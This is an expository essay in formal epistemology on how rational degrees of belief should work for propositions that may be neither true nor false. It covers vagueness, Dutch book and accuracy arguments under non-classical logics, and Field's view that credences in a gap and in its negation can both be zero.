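# Degrees of belief in propositions that may be neither true nor false

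## The question, and the kinds of proposition that raise it

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others. A commuter may be certain that the station has two platforms but only fairly confident that the next train will be on time. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a number from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). An agent's credence function, written B, assigns a credence to each proposition she has a view on, so B(A) = 0.8 means that she is fairly confident in A. On the standard theory, a rational agent's credences obey the rules of probability.

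Those rules rest on bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false, and some propositions seem not to fit it. One example is the proposition that a colour patch midway between red and orange is red. Many people would say that this proposition is neither true nor false, which is usually called a truth-value gap. How confident should someone be in a proposition that she fully or partly believes to be a gap? Hazlett, in *The Epistemology of Truth-Value Gaps*, starts from the idea that one ought to believe what is true and disbelieve what is false, and asks what one ought to do with a proposition that is neither. Suspending judgment seems natural, and from another angle so does disbelief. Hazlett argues that believing such a proposition is sometimes permissible too, but does not assume that any proposition really is a gap.

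### How the rules of probability depend on bivalence

Three axioms carry most of the theory. Credences are never negative. A logical truth gets credence 1. And if A and C cannot both be true, the credence in "A or C" is the sum of the credences in A and in C. Classical logic also contains the law of excluded middle, which makes "A or not A" a logical truth whatever A may be. Since A and not-A exclude each other, it follows that

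B(A) + B(not-A) = 1.

The probability axioms require that any confidence an agent withdraws from A go to not-A. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, gives the example of Patchy, a colour swatch on the borderline of red. A person who thinks there is no fact about whether Patchy is red may doubt even that Patchy is red or not red, but the axioms require her to be certain of it. Williams argues that anyone with some inclination to doubt the law of excluded middle, even someone undecided about logic, should not accept that credences which break the axioms are irrational.

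The dependence on bivalence is easier to see if one builds credences from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Suppose the agent spreads a total probability of 1 over the worlds. In each world A is either true (value 1) or false (value 0), and her credence in A is the average of these values, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. If she gives 0.6 to the worlds where it rains and 0.4 to the dry ones, her credence in rain is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to 1 is called a convex combination, and the credence functions one can build this way are exactly those that satisfy the axioms.

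Truth and falsity are not numbers, and any pair of numbers could label them, so the choice of 1 and 0 needs a reason. Williams argues that these are the credences an all-knowing agent would have, with full confidence in a truth and none in a falsehood. That justifies the two numbers, but it leaves open what value to assign to A in a world where A is neither true nor false. Classical theory has no value for this case because it assumes that there are no such worlds.

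### Four candidates for a gap

Vague words such as "red", "bald" and "tall" give rise to the most common candidates for propositions that are neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes the ancient puzzle behind them. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains makes a heap. The same reasoning applies to a row of patches that shade from red into orange by differences too small to see. No patch seems to be the last red one, and the patches in the middle are borderline cases, which the word "red" neither clearly fits nor clearly fails to fit. On most theories of vagueness, the difficulty comes from the meaning of the word, so looking more closely at a borderline patch would not settle whether it is red.

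Aristotle's example of a sea battle raises a different case. If "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true today, nothing can now prevent the battle, and if it is already false, nothing can bring the battle about. So if the battle may or may not happen, the statement seems to be neither true nor false. Williams (2008), in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, shows how several current accounts of time lead to the same conclusion. On one account, time branches into equally real futures, and a fair coin lands heads tomorrow in some and tails in others, so no single future settles whether "the coin will land heads" is true. On another, only the past and the present exist, and if the laws of nature are not deterministic, everything that exists is compatible with either result. Rumfitt (2018), in *Bivalence and Determinacy*, holds that statements about the future are true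 or false after all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* raises a further difficulty for anyone who denies this. People seem to speak correctly when they assert that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is hard to explain if no statement about the future is true.

Terms from superseded theories are a less familiar source of such propositions. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, points out that physicists before Newton did not distinguish an object's mass from its weight. They applied "heavier than" almost only to things at the surface of the earth, where mass and weight go together. Suppose a rock on the moon has more mass but less weight than a rock on the earth. Nothing in the old use of "heavier than" favours mass or weight, and Field concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether the moon rock is heavier in the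 pre-Newtonian sense. The term still had meaning, since the old statements are plainly true where mass and weight agree. Present-day terms may have the same problem. Einstein in effect discovered that "more massive than" is indeterminate between having more rest mass and having more momentum per unit velocity, and later physicists may find distinctions that nobody can yet draw.

The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is the least secure of the candidates. If it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. Calling it a gap, neither true nor false, seems to block this reasoning, which assumed that it had to be one or the other. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains, this doesn't work for "This sentence is not true". A gap is not true, so if the sentence is a gap then what it says is correct, and it is true. Saul Kripke's influential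 theory of truth leaves such sentences without a truth value and avoids contradiction, but nobody can then truly state, in the language to which the theory applies, that the liar is not true, because that statement repeats the liar.

### No fact, or a fact that nobody can know

A truth-value gap is different from a truth we cannot discover. Nobody may know whether a sea battle took place yesterday, but what happened yesterday still makes the statement true or false. Field gives a more extreme example. Suppose the universe is not deterministic, and consider some detail deep inside a particular black hole. Tidal forces would destroy any observer long before she could see it, and no one could predict it from the state of things outside. The laws of physics prevent anyone from finding out the answer, but there is one. Joe, by contrast, is a borderline case of being rich, and we already know his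 income, assets and debts, so no hidden fact about his finances is left to discover. Field thinks that science cannot do without this distinction. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no measurement could establish whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed over whether there was any fact to establish. Interpreters of quantum theory similarly disagree over whether a particle has a definite position while someone measures its momentum.

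The distinction matters for credence because the classical rules can handle the black hole case. An agent who cannot find out the answer can give the proposition a credence of 0.3 or 0.5, as she would with any other unknown.

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that propositions about borderline cases are true or false, though we cannot know which, and that there are no truth-value gaps. They think a sharp line divides the rich from the rest, and the red from the not-red. Speakers' use of the words fixes where the line runs, but in a way too intricate for anyone to trace. Field states a short argument for the view, using the example of a man named Joe. Joe is rich or Joe is not rich. If he is rich, then it is a determinate fact that he is; if he is not, then it is a determinate fact that he is not. So there is a determinate fact either way.

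If epistemicists are right, the problem of credence in gaps disappears. Every proposition is true or false, the agent's uncertainty about Patchy is ordinary ignorance, and her credences in "Patchy is red" and "Patchy is not red" must sum to 1. Epistemicists must accept, however, that some exact shade is the last red one. Field calls the position "beyond belief", and its defenders concede that it is counterintuitive. But it keeps the whole of classical logic, which every rival has to amend somewhere. In the argument about Joe, one can reject the opening premise, that Joe is rich or not rich, or accept it and deny that being rich entails being determinately rich.

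### "Patchy is red or not red"

Each of these responses corresponds to a semantics, a systematic account of how the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts. Those who reject the opening premise often use the strong Kleene tables, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, which have three statuses instead of two. Negation swaps truth and falsehood and leaves a gap as a gap. The entries for "and" and "or" are as follows; the order of A and C makes no difference.

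| A | C | A and C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | gap | gap | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| gap | gap | gap | gap |
| gap | false | false | gap |
| false | false | false | false |

Strong Kleene logic gives a compound a truth value whenever the parts that have one are enough to determine it. For example, a disjunction with one true disjunct is true, whatever the status of the other. If Patchy is borderline, "Patchy is red" and "Patchy is not red" are both gaps, so by the fourth row "Patchy is red or not red" is a gap too. Excluded middle therefore fails along with bivalence. In fact, strong Kleene logic has no logical truths, so the axiom that logical truths get credence 1 applies to nothing.

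Many people find this hard to accept. It seems certain that there either will or will not be a sea battle tomorrow, whatever one thinks of the two halves. Writing "true" in the fourth row of the table would not solve the problem. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that would also make true a disjunction of two unrelated propositions that are neither true nor false, such as "the fleets will fight tomorrow or rain will fall". As long as the status of a disjunction depends only on the statuses of its parts, the two disjunctions must have the same status.

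Supervaluation gives up that dependence. The word "red" is imprecise, but one could make it precise by drawing a line somewhere among the borderline shades, and many such lines respect everything that speakers have already fixed about the word. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise a gap. "Patchy is red" is a gap because some acceptable lines put Patchy on the red side and others do not. But every line puts Patchy on one side or the other, so "Patchy is red or not red" is true. Supervaluation thus drops bivalence but keeps excluded middle, and a disjunction can be true when neither disjunct is.

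A supervaluationist can accept excluded middle without accepting bivalence. Excluded middle seems to lead to bivalence because Patchy is red or not red; if Patchy is red, then "Patchy is red" is true, and if not, it is false. The supervaluationist rejects both conditionals. On a line that puts Patchy among the reds, Patchy is red, but "Patchy is red" is still not true, because truth requires all the acceptable lines to agree. Similar reasoning yields the odd result that the row of patches has a last red member, although it is not true of any patch that it is the last. Field worries about the word "acceptable". The acceptable lines are those that count as red everything determinately red and leave out everything determinately not red, where "determinately" means settled as true. So one needs to grasp determinacy before supervaluation can explain it.

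On a third approach, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. If Patchy lies exactly midway, "Patchy is red" might be true to degree 0.5. Under the usual rules, a negation gets 1 minus the degree of the original and a disjunction gets the higher of the degrees of its parts, so "Patchy is red or not red" is also true to degree 0.5. Dorothy Edgington has proposed degrees that follow different rules and preserve classical logic, so the disjunction is fully true. Any theory of this kind must explain what a degree of truth is and why Patchy should have 0.5 and not 0.48. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and saturation so that neither is redder than the other, whereas two numbers must be equal unless one is greater.

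None of this yet determines what credence to have in a proposition that is neither true nor false. Williams notes that the strong Kleene tables are compatible with an all-knowing agent rejecting such a proposition outright, being half confident of it, or even being certain of it. Tim Maudlin, who uses the same tables for the liar paradox, holds that a proposition's being neither true nor false gives no guidance for belief at all.

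### Sentences, propositions and the numbers for Patchy

Truth-value gaps may also belong only to sentences, not to propositions. If a name in a sentence stands for nothing, one can say that the sentence is neither true nor false because it expresses no proposition, and that every proposition is still true or false. Rumfitt treats the liar sentence similarly, taking the derivation of the contradiction as a proof that the sentence expresses no complete thought. Rumfitt suggests that other sentences have several equally legitimate readings, some true and some false, and say no single thing. On either account, the agent has no gappy proposition to be more or less confident in, and the remaining question is what the words express, if anything. The original question arises only if propositions themselves can be neither true nor false. Field allows for this by declining to use a notion of proposition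 on which "Sam is rich" expresses a proposition only if Sam is not a borderline case.

Let A be the proposition, in Field's undemanding sense, that Patchy is red. An agent has glimpsed Patchy in poor light. She gives probability 0.2 to its being a clear red, so that A is true; 0.1 to its being a clear orange, so that A is false; and 0.7 to its lying in between, so that A is neither. These possibilities exclude one another and cover every case, and they sum to 1. The example ignores the further complication that "borderline" may have borderline cases of its own. For an epistemicist the 0.7 is really divided between truth and falsity in some proportion, and her credence in A should lie somewhere from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on the division. For everyone else the weighted average has a hole in it:

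B(A) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × ?

Philosophers disagree about what credence an agent should have in a proposition A when she is certain that A is a gap, meaning neither true nor false. Some, including Field, say 0, so that she has no confidence in A and none in not-A. Others say an intermediate value such as 0.5, because they think confidence in a proposition should match how close it comes to being true. A third view is that she should have no credence in A at all, not even 0. A fourth is that her credence is unsettled, so that a range of numbers describe her state equally well and there is no fact about which is right.

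## The coherence test when propositions can be neither true nor false

One way to show that an agent's credences are irrational is to find a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers individually fair but that together lose her money however things turn out. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, which mentions it only in passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that philosophers have disagreed ever since about what Ramsey meant to show and whether the argument can be made to work. If every proposition is true or false, an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when her credences break the rules of probability. The same test could help to choose between the rival credences in a proposition that is neither true nor false, but first we need a way to settle bets on such a proposition.

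### Evaluation functions

A £1 bet on A pays £1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. These payments match the credence an all-knowing agent would have in A. *Betting on Quantum Objects* (Steeger 2017) uses this match to extend betting to propositions that are neither true nor false. Each way the world might be has an evaluation function V, which assigns to every proposition the credence that someone who knew everything about that world ought to have. The bookie then pays £V(A) on a £1 bet on A.

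Steeger suggests that any reasonable V gives 1 to truths and 0 to falsehoods, and gives equal values to propositions with the same status. Every gap then gets the same number, the gap value g. For Patchy there are three evaluation functions:

| Patchy's colour | V(A) | V(not-A) |
|---|---|---|
| clear red | 1 | 0 |
| clear orange | 0 | 1 |
| in between | g | g |

The gap value g is the value a proposition takes in the weighted average when it is neither true nor false. If an agent gives probability 0.2 to A being true, 0.1 to A being false and 0.7 to A being neither, her credence in A is 0.2 + 0.7g and her credence in not-A is 0.1 + 0.7g. If g = 0, the two credences are 0.2 and 0.1; if g = ½, they are 0.55 and 0.45; if g = 1, they are 0.9 and 0.8.

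### The betting game

In the game, the agent announces her credences, and a bookie then picks some propositions and sets a stake s on each. For a bet on A with a positive stake, the agent pays the bookie B(A)·s, where B(A) is her credence in A, and the bookie later pays her V(A)·s. If B(A) = 0.55 and the stake is £10, she pays £5.50 and gets back £10 if A is true, nothing if A is false and £10g if A is neither.

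A negative stake reverses the roles. With a stake of −£10, the bookie pays the agent £5.50 now, and she pays the bookie V(A) × £10 later. Whether the stake s is positive or negative, her net gain is s(V(A) − B(A)).

The agent has to buy and sell at the same price because that price is supposed to express her degree of belief. Wroński and Godziszewski (2016), in *Dutch Books and nonclassical probability spaces*, define it as the price she would choose if she knew she had to bet, wanted to avoid a loss, and did not know whether she would be buying or selling. She would avoid setting it too high in case she had to buy, or too low in case she had to sell.

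The agent is open to a Dutch book if there are propositions A₁, …, Aₙ and stakes s₁, …, sₙ such that, for every evaluation function V,

s₁(V(A₁) − B(A₁)) + … + sₙ(V(Aₙ) − B(Aₙ)) < 0.

Steeger imagines a bookie with perfect knowledge of the world, since no human could settle some of these bets. But the bookie cannot use that knowledge to choose the stakes, because one set of stakes has to win under every V. A bookie who could use it could beat anyone less than certain of the truth.

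Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in "Patchy is red" and 0.3 in "Patchy is not red". The bookie sets a stake of −£1 on each, so the agent receives £0.60 in total and owes whatever the two bets pay.

| | She pays if g = ½ | Net result | She pays if g = 0 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | £1 | −£0.40 | £1 | −£0.40 |
| A is false | £1 | −£0.40 | £1 | −£0.40 |
| A is a gap | £0.50 + £0.50 | −£0.40 | £0 | +£0.60 |

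If g = ½, she loses £0.40 for certain. If g = 0, she makes money when Patchy is borderline, so these bets are not a Dutch book. The bookie could still try infinitely many other stakes, so showing that she is safe requires a general result.

### Which credences are coherent

De Finetti proved the result for classical logic. In *A note on the Dutch Book method* (2001), Paris gave a general proof and applied it to several non-classical logics, and Kühr and Mundici (2007) extended the result to cases with infinitely many truth values. Suppose that every evaluation function gives a value to every proposition, and that the set of evaluation functions is closed under limits, meaning that it contains any function its members approach arbitrarily closely. Then a credence function defined on all the propositions is coherent if and only if it is a convex combination of evaluation functions or a limit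 of such combinations. Patchy has only three evaluation functions, so limits make no difference there.

One half of the proof shows that if an agent's degrees of belief B are a convex combination (a weighted average) of evaluation functions, she cannot lose money under every evaluation function, whatever the stakes. Her average net result, using the same weights that produced B, is zero, because the average of the payouts V(A)·s is B(A)·s, which is the price she paid. If she lost money under every evaluation function, this average would be negative, so there is at least one under which she does not lose.

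The agent with credences of 0.2 in A and 0.1 in not-A, with g = 0, can serve as a check. If the bookie sets stakes s on A and t on not-A, the agent's gain is 0.8s − 0.1t if A is true, −0.2s + 0.9t if A is false, and −0.2s − 0.1t if A is a gap. These gains, weighted by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, add up to zero for any s and t.

The averaging argument also covers limits of convex combinations if the set of possible valuations is closed. A Dutch book contains finitely many bets, so only finitely many propositions matter, and over finitely many propositions the convex combinations of a closed set already include all their limits. If the set is not closed, the argument can fail. Suppose V(A) could be ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but never 0. A credence of 0 in A is a limit of these values, but an agent with that credence will sell a bet on A for nothing and then have to pay out something in every case.

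The other half of the proof shows that every other credence function is open to a Dutch book. With two propositions, an agent's credences are a point b in a square, with her credence in A along one side and her credence in not-A along the other. Each evaluation function is also a point, and their convex combinations fill the shape that has those points as its corners. If b lies outside the shape, some point k of the shape is nearest to b. The bookie can use the two components of the arrow from k to b as the stakes.

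No point of the shape lies on b's side of the line through k at right angles to the arrow. If a point v did, a short step from k towards v would lead to a point closer to b, and that point would still be in the shape, because the shape contains the straight line between any two of its points. But k is the closest point in the shape to b. The line therefore separates b from every evaluation function, so the agent loses at least the squared length of the arrow, whichever V applies. With more propositions, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line, but the argument is the same.

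For the credences (0.3, 0.3) with g = ½, the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), so the arrow from that point to the credences is (−0.2, −0.2). Stakes of −£0.20 on each proposition cost the agent 0.2² + 0.2² = £0.08 for certain. Stakes five times as large cost her the £0.40 in the table above.

### The triangle for A and not-A

For the pair (A, not-A), the evaluation functions are the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (g, g), and the coherent credences form the triangle with these corners. Suppose an agent gives weight w to the case where A is a gap. Her credences then satisfy

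B(A) + B(not-A) = 1 − (1 − 2g)w.

If g = 0, the triangle contains every pair of credences that sums to 1 or less, and the difference from 1 is the weight the agent gives to a gap. If g = 1, it contains every pair that sums to 1 or more. If g = ½, the point (½, ½) lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the triangle collapses to that line. The credences must then sum to 1, as the classical axioms require, even if she is certain that A is a gap.

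The credences (0.3, 0.3) fall inside the triangle when g = 0, because they equal 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 0). So no choice of stakes can guarantee her a loss. The same is true for any g up to 0.3. If g = 0.4, she loses £0.20 on the bets in the table when A is neither true nor false, and £0.40 otherwise.

A classical agent, whose credences in A and not-A sum to 1, passes the test on this pair for every g, because her credences are a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone. The test becomes more demanding once she also has credences in "determinately A", "determinately not-A" and "A is a gap", each of which is either true or false in the example. If these credences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, her credence in A must be exactly 0.2 + 0.7g. Suppose g = 0 and her credence in A is 0.55. The bookie sells her a £1 bet on A for £0.55 and buys a £1 bet on "determinately A" from her for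 £0.20. With g = 0 these bets pay the same amount in every case, so the payouts cancel and she loses £0.35 whatever colour Patchy is.

### Accuracy instead of money

Losing money is a practical problem, and it's not obvious that it shows anything wrong with a belief. In 1998 James Joyce gave an argument for the probability axioms that doesn't involve money. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, describes the steps that Joyce's argument shares with most others of its kind. One first chooses a measure of how far an agent's credences are from those of an all-knowing agent. One then adopts the principle that credences are irrational if some alternative would be more accurate in every possible world. Finally, one proves that all credences that break the axioms have such an alternative.

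Joyce assumed bivalence. Williams removed that assumption in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) by measuring how far credences are from whatever values the evaluation functions assign. Under Joyce's assumptions about accuracy, rational credences must still be weighted averages of those values.

A common measure is squared error, which adds up the squares of the differences between the agent's credences and the ideal ones. With g = ½, the results for two agents are as follows:

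| | Ideal credences | Error of (0.3, 0.3) | Error of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | (1, 0) | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| A is false | (0, 1) | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| A is a gap | (½, ½) | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0 |

The agent with (0.5, 0.5) is closer to the ideal in every case, so the agent with (0.3, 0.3) could have improved her accuracy without knowing anything about Patchy. If g = 0, the ideal credences in the gap case are (0, 0), so (0.3, 0.3) has an error of 0.18 in that case and (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.50. Neither agent then does better in every case.

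The margin of 0.08 in each row is also the sure loss at stakes of −£0.20. The match follows from the proof about bets, where k was the coherent point nearest to b and every evaluation function lay on the far side of a line through k. So k is closer than b to every evaluation function, and its squared error is smaller by at least the squared distance between k and b. Williams notes that, for squared error, the betting result and the accuracy result are essentially the same.

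The argument also needs the converse, that coherent credences never have a rival that is more accurate in every case. Otherwise, having such a rival would not be a special fault of incoherent credences. The converse holds for squared error. Suppose B is a weighted average of evaluation functions. The average squared error, using the same weights, is lowest for B itself, so no rival can be more accurate than B in every case. The same reasoning applies to all strictly proper measures, on which an agent whose credences are probabilities always expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others.

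The converse does not hold under every measure of inaccuracy. Suppose exactly one of three runners will win, and an agent has credence ⅓ in each. If inaccuracy is the sum of the absolute differences between credence and truth value, her error is ⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 4/3 whoever wins. An agent with credence 0 in all three has an error of 1 whoever wins, although she is open to a Dutch book. Anyone who argues from accuracy must therefore explain why squared error is a better measure than absolute difference.

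Molinari reports that most critics of Joyce's argument attack its assumptions, not its theorem. Some hold that accuracy is not all that matters, because a belief should also fit the evidence. Others object to the conditions that Joyce places on accuracy measures. In 1982, Dennis Lindley used weaker conditions and reached a weaker conclusion. He showed that if no rival credences are more accurate in every case, the credences need not be probabilities, but a fixed rescaling, which depends on the measure, turns them into probabilities. Molinari extends Lindley's result to a family of logics whose evaluation functions use only the values 0 and 1, and shows that the converse also holds for some reasonable measures.

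Even with a converse, coherence is not enough for rationality. In Molinari's example, an agent knows that an urn contains five red balls and five black ones. A credence of 0.9 that the next ball will be red can be part of a coherent set of credences, but it doesn't fit her evidence.

### Which rules of probability survive

Any equation or inequality between sums of credences that holds for every evaluation function also holds for every weighted average of them. The rules that a coherent agent's credences must satisfy can therefore be found from the evaluation functions alone.

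Whether a rule about logical truth or entailment still holds depends on how entailment is defined when there are gaps. Williams and Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, use a "no drop" definition, on which A entails C if no evaluation function gives A a higher value than C. Three rules then hold whatever the gap value is. Logical truths, which have value 1 on every evaluation function, get credence 1. Contradictions that have value 0 on every evaluation function get credence 0. If A entails C, credence in C must be at least as high as credence in A.

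Which propositions count as logical truths or contradictions depends on g. On the strong Kleene tables with g = 0, "A or not A" is not a logical truth, but "A and not A" always has value 0 and so entails everything. With g = 1, "A or not A" always has value 1, but "A and not A" can also have value 1. Williams suggests that a status with this value is better described as "both true and false". With g = ½, "A or not A" is not a logical truth and "A and not A" does not entail everything.

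The addition rule is less robust. The classical rule has a general form, called inclusion–exclusion, that covers propositions which may be true together:

B(A or C) + B(A and C) = B(A) + B(C).

The rule c(A or C) + c(A and C) = c(A) + c(C) holds for all coherent credences c if and only if every evaluation function satisfies it. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions*, calls logics whose evaluation functions all satisfy the rule additive, and notes that they are common. They include the best-known logics with degrees of truth. The strong Kleene tables satisfy the rule for any value g assigned to gaps. For example, if A is true and C is a gap, then "A or C" is true and "A and C" is a gap, so both sides equal 1 + g.

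Supervaluation does not satisfy it. These are the credences of the agent with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for Patchy:

| | A | not-A | A or not-A | A and not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong Kleene, g = 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| strong Kleene, g = ½ | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| strong Kleene, g = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| supervaluation, g = 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

In each Kleene row, the first two numbers and the last two have the same sum. In the supervaluation row, the first two sum to 0.3 and the last two sum to 1, because the agent is certain that Patchy is red or not red but doubts that Patchy is red and also doubts that Patchy is not red.

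A further question is whether the surviving rules are complete, so that any agent who obeys them is coherent. Paris found conditions under which four rules are enough: the rules for logical truths, contradictions and entailment, together with inclusion–exclusion. The conditions, as Williams reports them, are:

- evaluation functions use only the values 0 and 1;
- a conjunction has value 1 exactly when both its parts do, and a disjunction has value 0 exactly when both its parts do;
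- entailment follows the no-drop definition.

Classical logic meets these conditions, and so do the strong Kleene tables with g = 0 or g = 1. Supervaluation violates the condition on disjunctions, since "Patchy is red or not red" can have value 1 when both parts have value 0. Under supervaluation with g = 0, a weaker inequality must replace inclusion–exclusion, and the coherent credences are the Dempster–Shafer functions.

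The strong Kleene tables with g = ½ break the condition on values, and there the four rules let through incoherent agents. The credences in the first row of the table obey all four, even with entailment defined for g = ½. But 0.2 and 0.1 do not sum to 1, so the agent is open to a Dutch book. A complete list for g = ½ has to include the rule B(not-A) = 1 − B(A). It also needs a rule for dividing a proposition into cases:

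B(A) = B(A and C) + B(A and not-C) − B(A and not-A and C and not-C).

The last term corrects for double counting when A and C are both gaps. Each of the two cases then has value ½, so they add up to 1, but A itself has value ½.

Bradley uses work by the mathematician Gustave Choquet to explain why intermediate values cause this difficulty. The four rules depend only on the pattern of entailments, and the extreme credence functions that obey them use only the values 0 and 1. So the rules are complete only if every one of these extreme functions is an average of admissible evaluation functions. With g = ½, the function that gives 0 to both A and not-A respects the entailments but is not such an average.

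### Sure losses and sure gains

Alan Hájek objects in *Arguments for—or against—Probabilism?* (2008) that theorems like these do not by themselves show that incoherence is irrational. The betting theorem shows that for every incoherent agent there is a set of bets, each fair by her own credences, on which she is certain to lose. But if she takes the other side of each bet, which she also considers fair, she is certain to win. With g = ½, the agent with credences (0.3, 0.3) can buy both bets for £0.60 and collect £1 whatever happens. A coherent agent never has this opportunity. If the fact that an incoherent agent can face a sure loss counts against incoherence, the fact that she can secure a sure gain seems to count equally in its favour.

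Hájek also considers a repair. An agent who regards £0.50 as a fair price for a bet should be happy to pay £0.40 for it, so the argument ought to cover all the bets that she regards as fair or better than fair. Coherent agents can then make sure gains too. With g = ½, an agent with credences (0.5, 0.5) makes a sure £0.20 if someone sells her both bets at £0.40 each. But a coherent agent still cannot suffer a sure loss, because her average result on such bets, weighted as in the proof, is never below zero. Sure losses and sure gains are therefore no longer symmetrical, since only incoherent agents are open to sure losses.

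Hájek raises the same worry about accuracy arguments. Showing that every incoherent credence function has a more accurate rival does not support coherence if coherent functions have such rivals too. Strictly proper measures of accuracy meet this objection, but a critic can still ask why accuracy should be measured that way.

Another reply to the betting argument is that the agent might not accept the bets. Wroński and Godziszewski argue in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist* that the classical argument fails against a certain class of agents whose credences are not probabilities. Whether an agent accepts a bet depends largely on how she gets from her credences to a fair price. Suppose she has credence 0.3 in A and 0.3 in not-A, and considers a £1 bet on A at price q. She might weight the gain of 1 − q by her credence in A and the loss of q by her credence in not-A. The two balance when 0.3(1 −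 q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 0.5. She would then refuse to sell the bet for £0.30, so the bookie's plan would fail.

This reply is weaker when the agent has probabilities for all three cases. The calculation just given ignores the case in which A is a gap, where the bet may also pay something. Suppose she gives probability 0.2 to A being true, 0.1 to its being false and 0.7 to its being a gap. The average payout of a £1 bet on A is then 0.2 + 0.7g, where g is the payout if A is a gap, and she has a clear reason to treat that average as the fair price. It remains open whether her credence in A has to equal this price. An agent who denies that it does can avoid every Dutch book by setting her prices by the average, whatever her credence in A is.

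One can also read a Dutch book as a sign that an agent's credences are inconsistent, rather than as a prediction of how she would bet. Williams says that her credences commit her to accepting each bet in the set, but that she obviously ought to reject the set as a whole. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether any bookie exists. The argument still assumes that credences are fair prices and that the bookie pays the right amount when a proposition is neither true nor false.

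### The choice of evaluation functions

None of these results determines what an all-knowing agent would believe about a gap, or what a bet on one should pay. The payout might differ from the ideal credence, and then the betting test and the accuracy test could conflict. Some philosophers would leave V(A) undefined when A is a gap, so that the bookie accepts no bet on A in that case.

An agent who is unsure of the gap value can include several possible values in her set of evaluation functions. Williams recommends something like this for people who are undecided about which logic is correct. If the agent with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 is evenly divided between g = 0 and g = ½, her average gap value is ¼, and her credences in A and not-A are 0.375 and 0.275. But adding a function to the set may enlarge the range of coherent credences and never shrinks it. If she admits every g from 0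 to 1, the evaluation functions include the four corners of the square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their weighted averages fill the square, so any pair of credences in A and not-A is coherent.

The test therefore can't settle whether a pair of credences is coherent until someone chooses the evaluation functions, and different choices can give opposite results. Suppose two agents are both certain that A is a gap. One has credence 0 in both A and not-A, and the other has credence ½ in each. If g = ½, the bookie buys £1 bets on A and not-A from the first agent for nothing, and she has to pay out £1 in every case. If g = 0, the bookie sells the second agent the same two bets for £1 in total and a £1 bet on "A is a gap" for another £1. Exactly one of the three bets pays, so she spends £2 and gets back £1. The first agent is coherent if g = 0, and the second is coherent if g = ½.

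## Credence zero in the proposition and in its negation

Hartry Field argues that an agent who is certain that A is a gap should have credence 0 in both A and not-A, a pair that is coherent if bets on gaps pay nothing. Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, describe this view, now called rejectionism, as a minority position that most people find surprising when the gap comes from an ordinary vague word. Field came to it while trying to explain why it seems pointless to speculate about some questions.

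### Questions with no answer

*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses Joe, a borderline case of being rich. Once we know everything about his finances, it seems misguided to wonder whether he is rich. But anyone who keeps classical logic accepts that Joe is rich or Joe is not rich, and it is then natural to wonder which.

One could stipulate that it is part of the meaning of "determinately" that nobody should speculate about questions without determinate answers. Field finds this feeble, because speculation can be misguided for many reasons, such as that nobody could ever discover the answer or that people would laugh at the question. To single out the right reason, one would have to say that any answer goes beyond the determinate facts, which explains "determinately" in terms of itself.

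Field's solution is to describe the credences of someone who thinks that a question has no answer. If she thought that it had one, her credences in A and not-A would sum to 1. For Field, regarding A as a gap consists in having credences in A and not-A that sum to less than 1, and the size of the shortfall measures how far she regards it as one. If she fully regards A as a gap, she has credence zero in both. She can have these credences without having the word "determinately" in her language. Field compares the case with objective chance, which nobody can define in more basic terms but which we understand through its links to credence.

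Two of Field's examples come from mathematics. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle how many real numbers there are. A mathematician whose credences in some answer and its negation sum to 1 will ask which is right and look for evidence. One who has credence 0 in both will think that talk of evidence is misguided and that each possibility is worth developing. The other example, which Field takes from Robert Brandom, concerns the two square roots of −1, which we call i and −i. Suppose an isolated community discovers them and names them "/" and "\\". The two roots have the same mathematical structure, so nothing could settle which of the community's names stands for i. Field's agent has credence 0 in "/ is i" and in "\\ is i", but credence 1 in "/ is i or \\ is i".

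### Building the credences

Field constructs these credences from a function P that obeys all the classical rules of probability and covers propositions containing "determinately" as well as ordinary ones. The agent's credence in any proposition C is then

Q(C) = P(determinately C).

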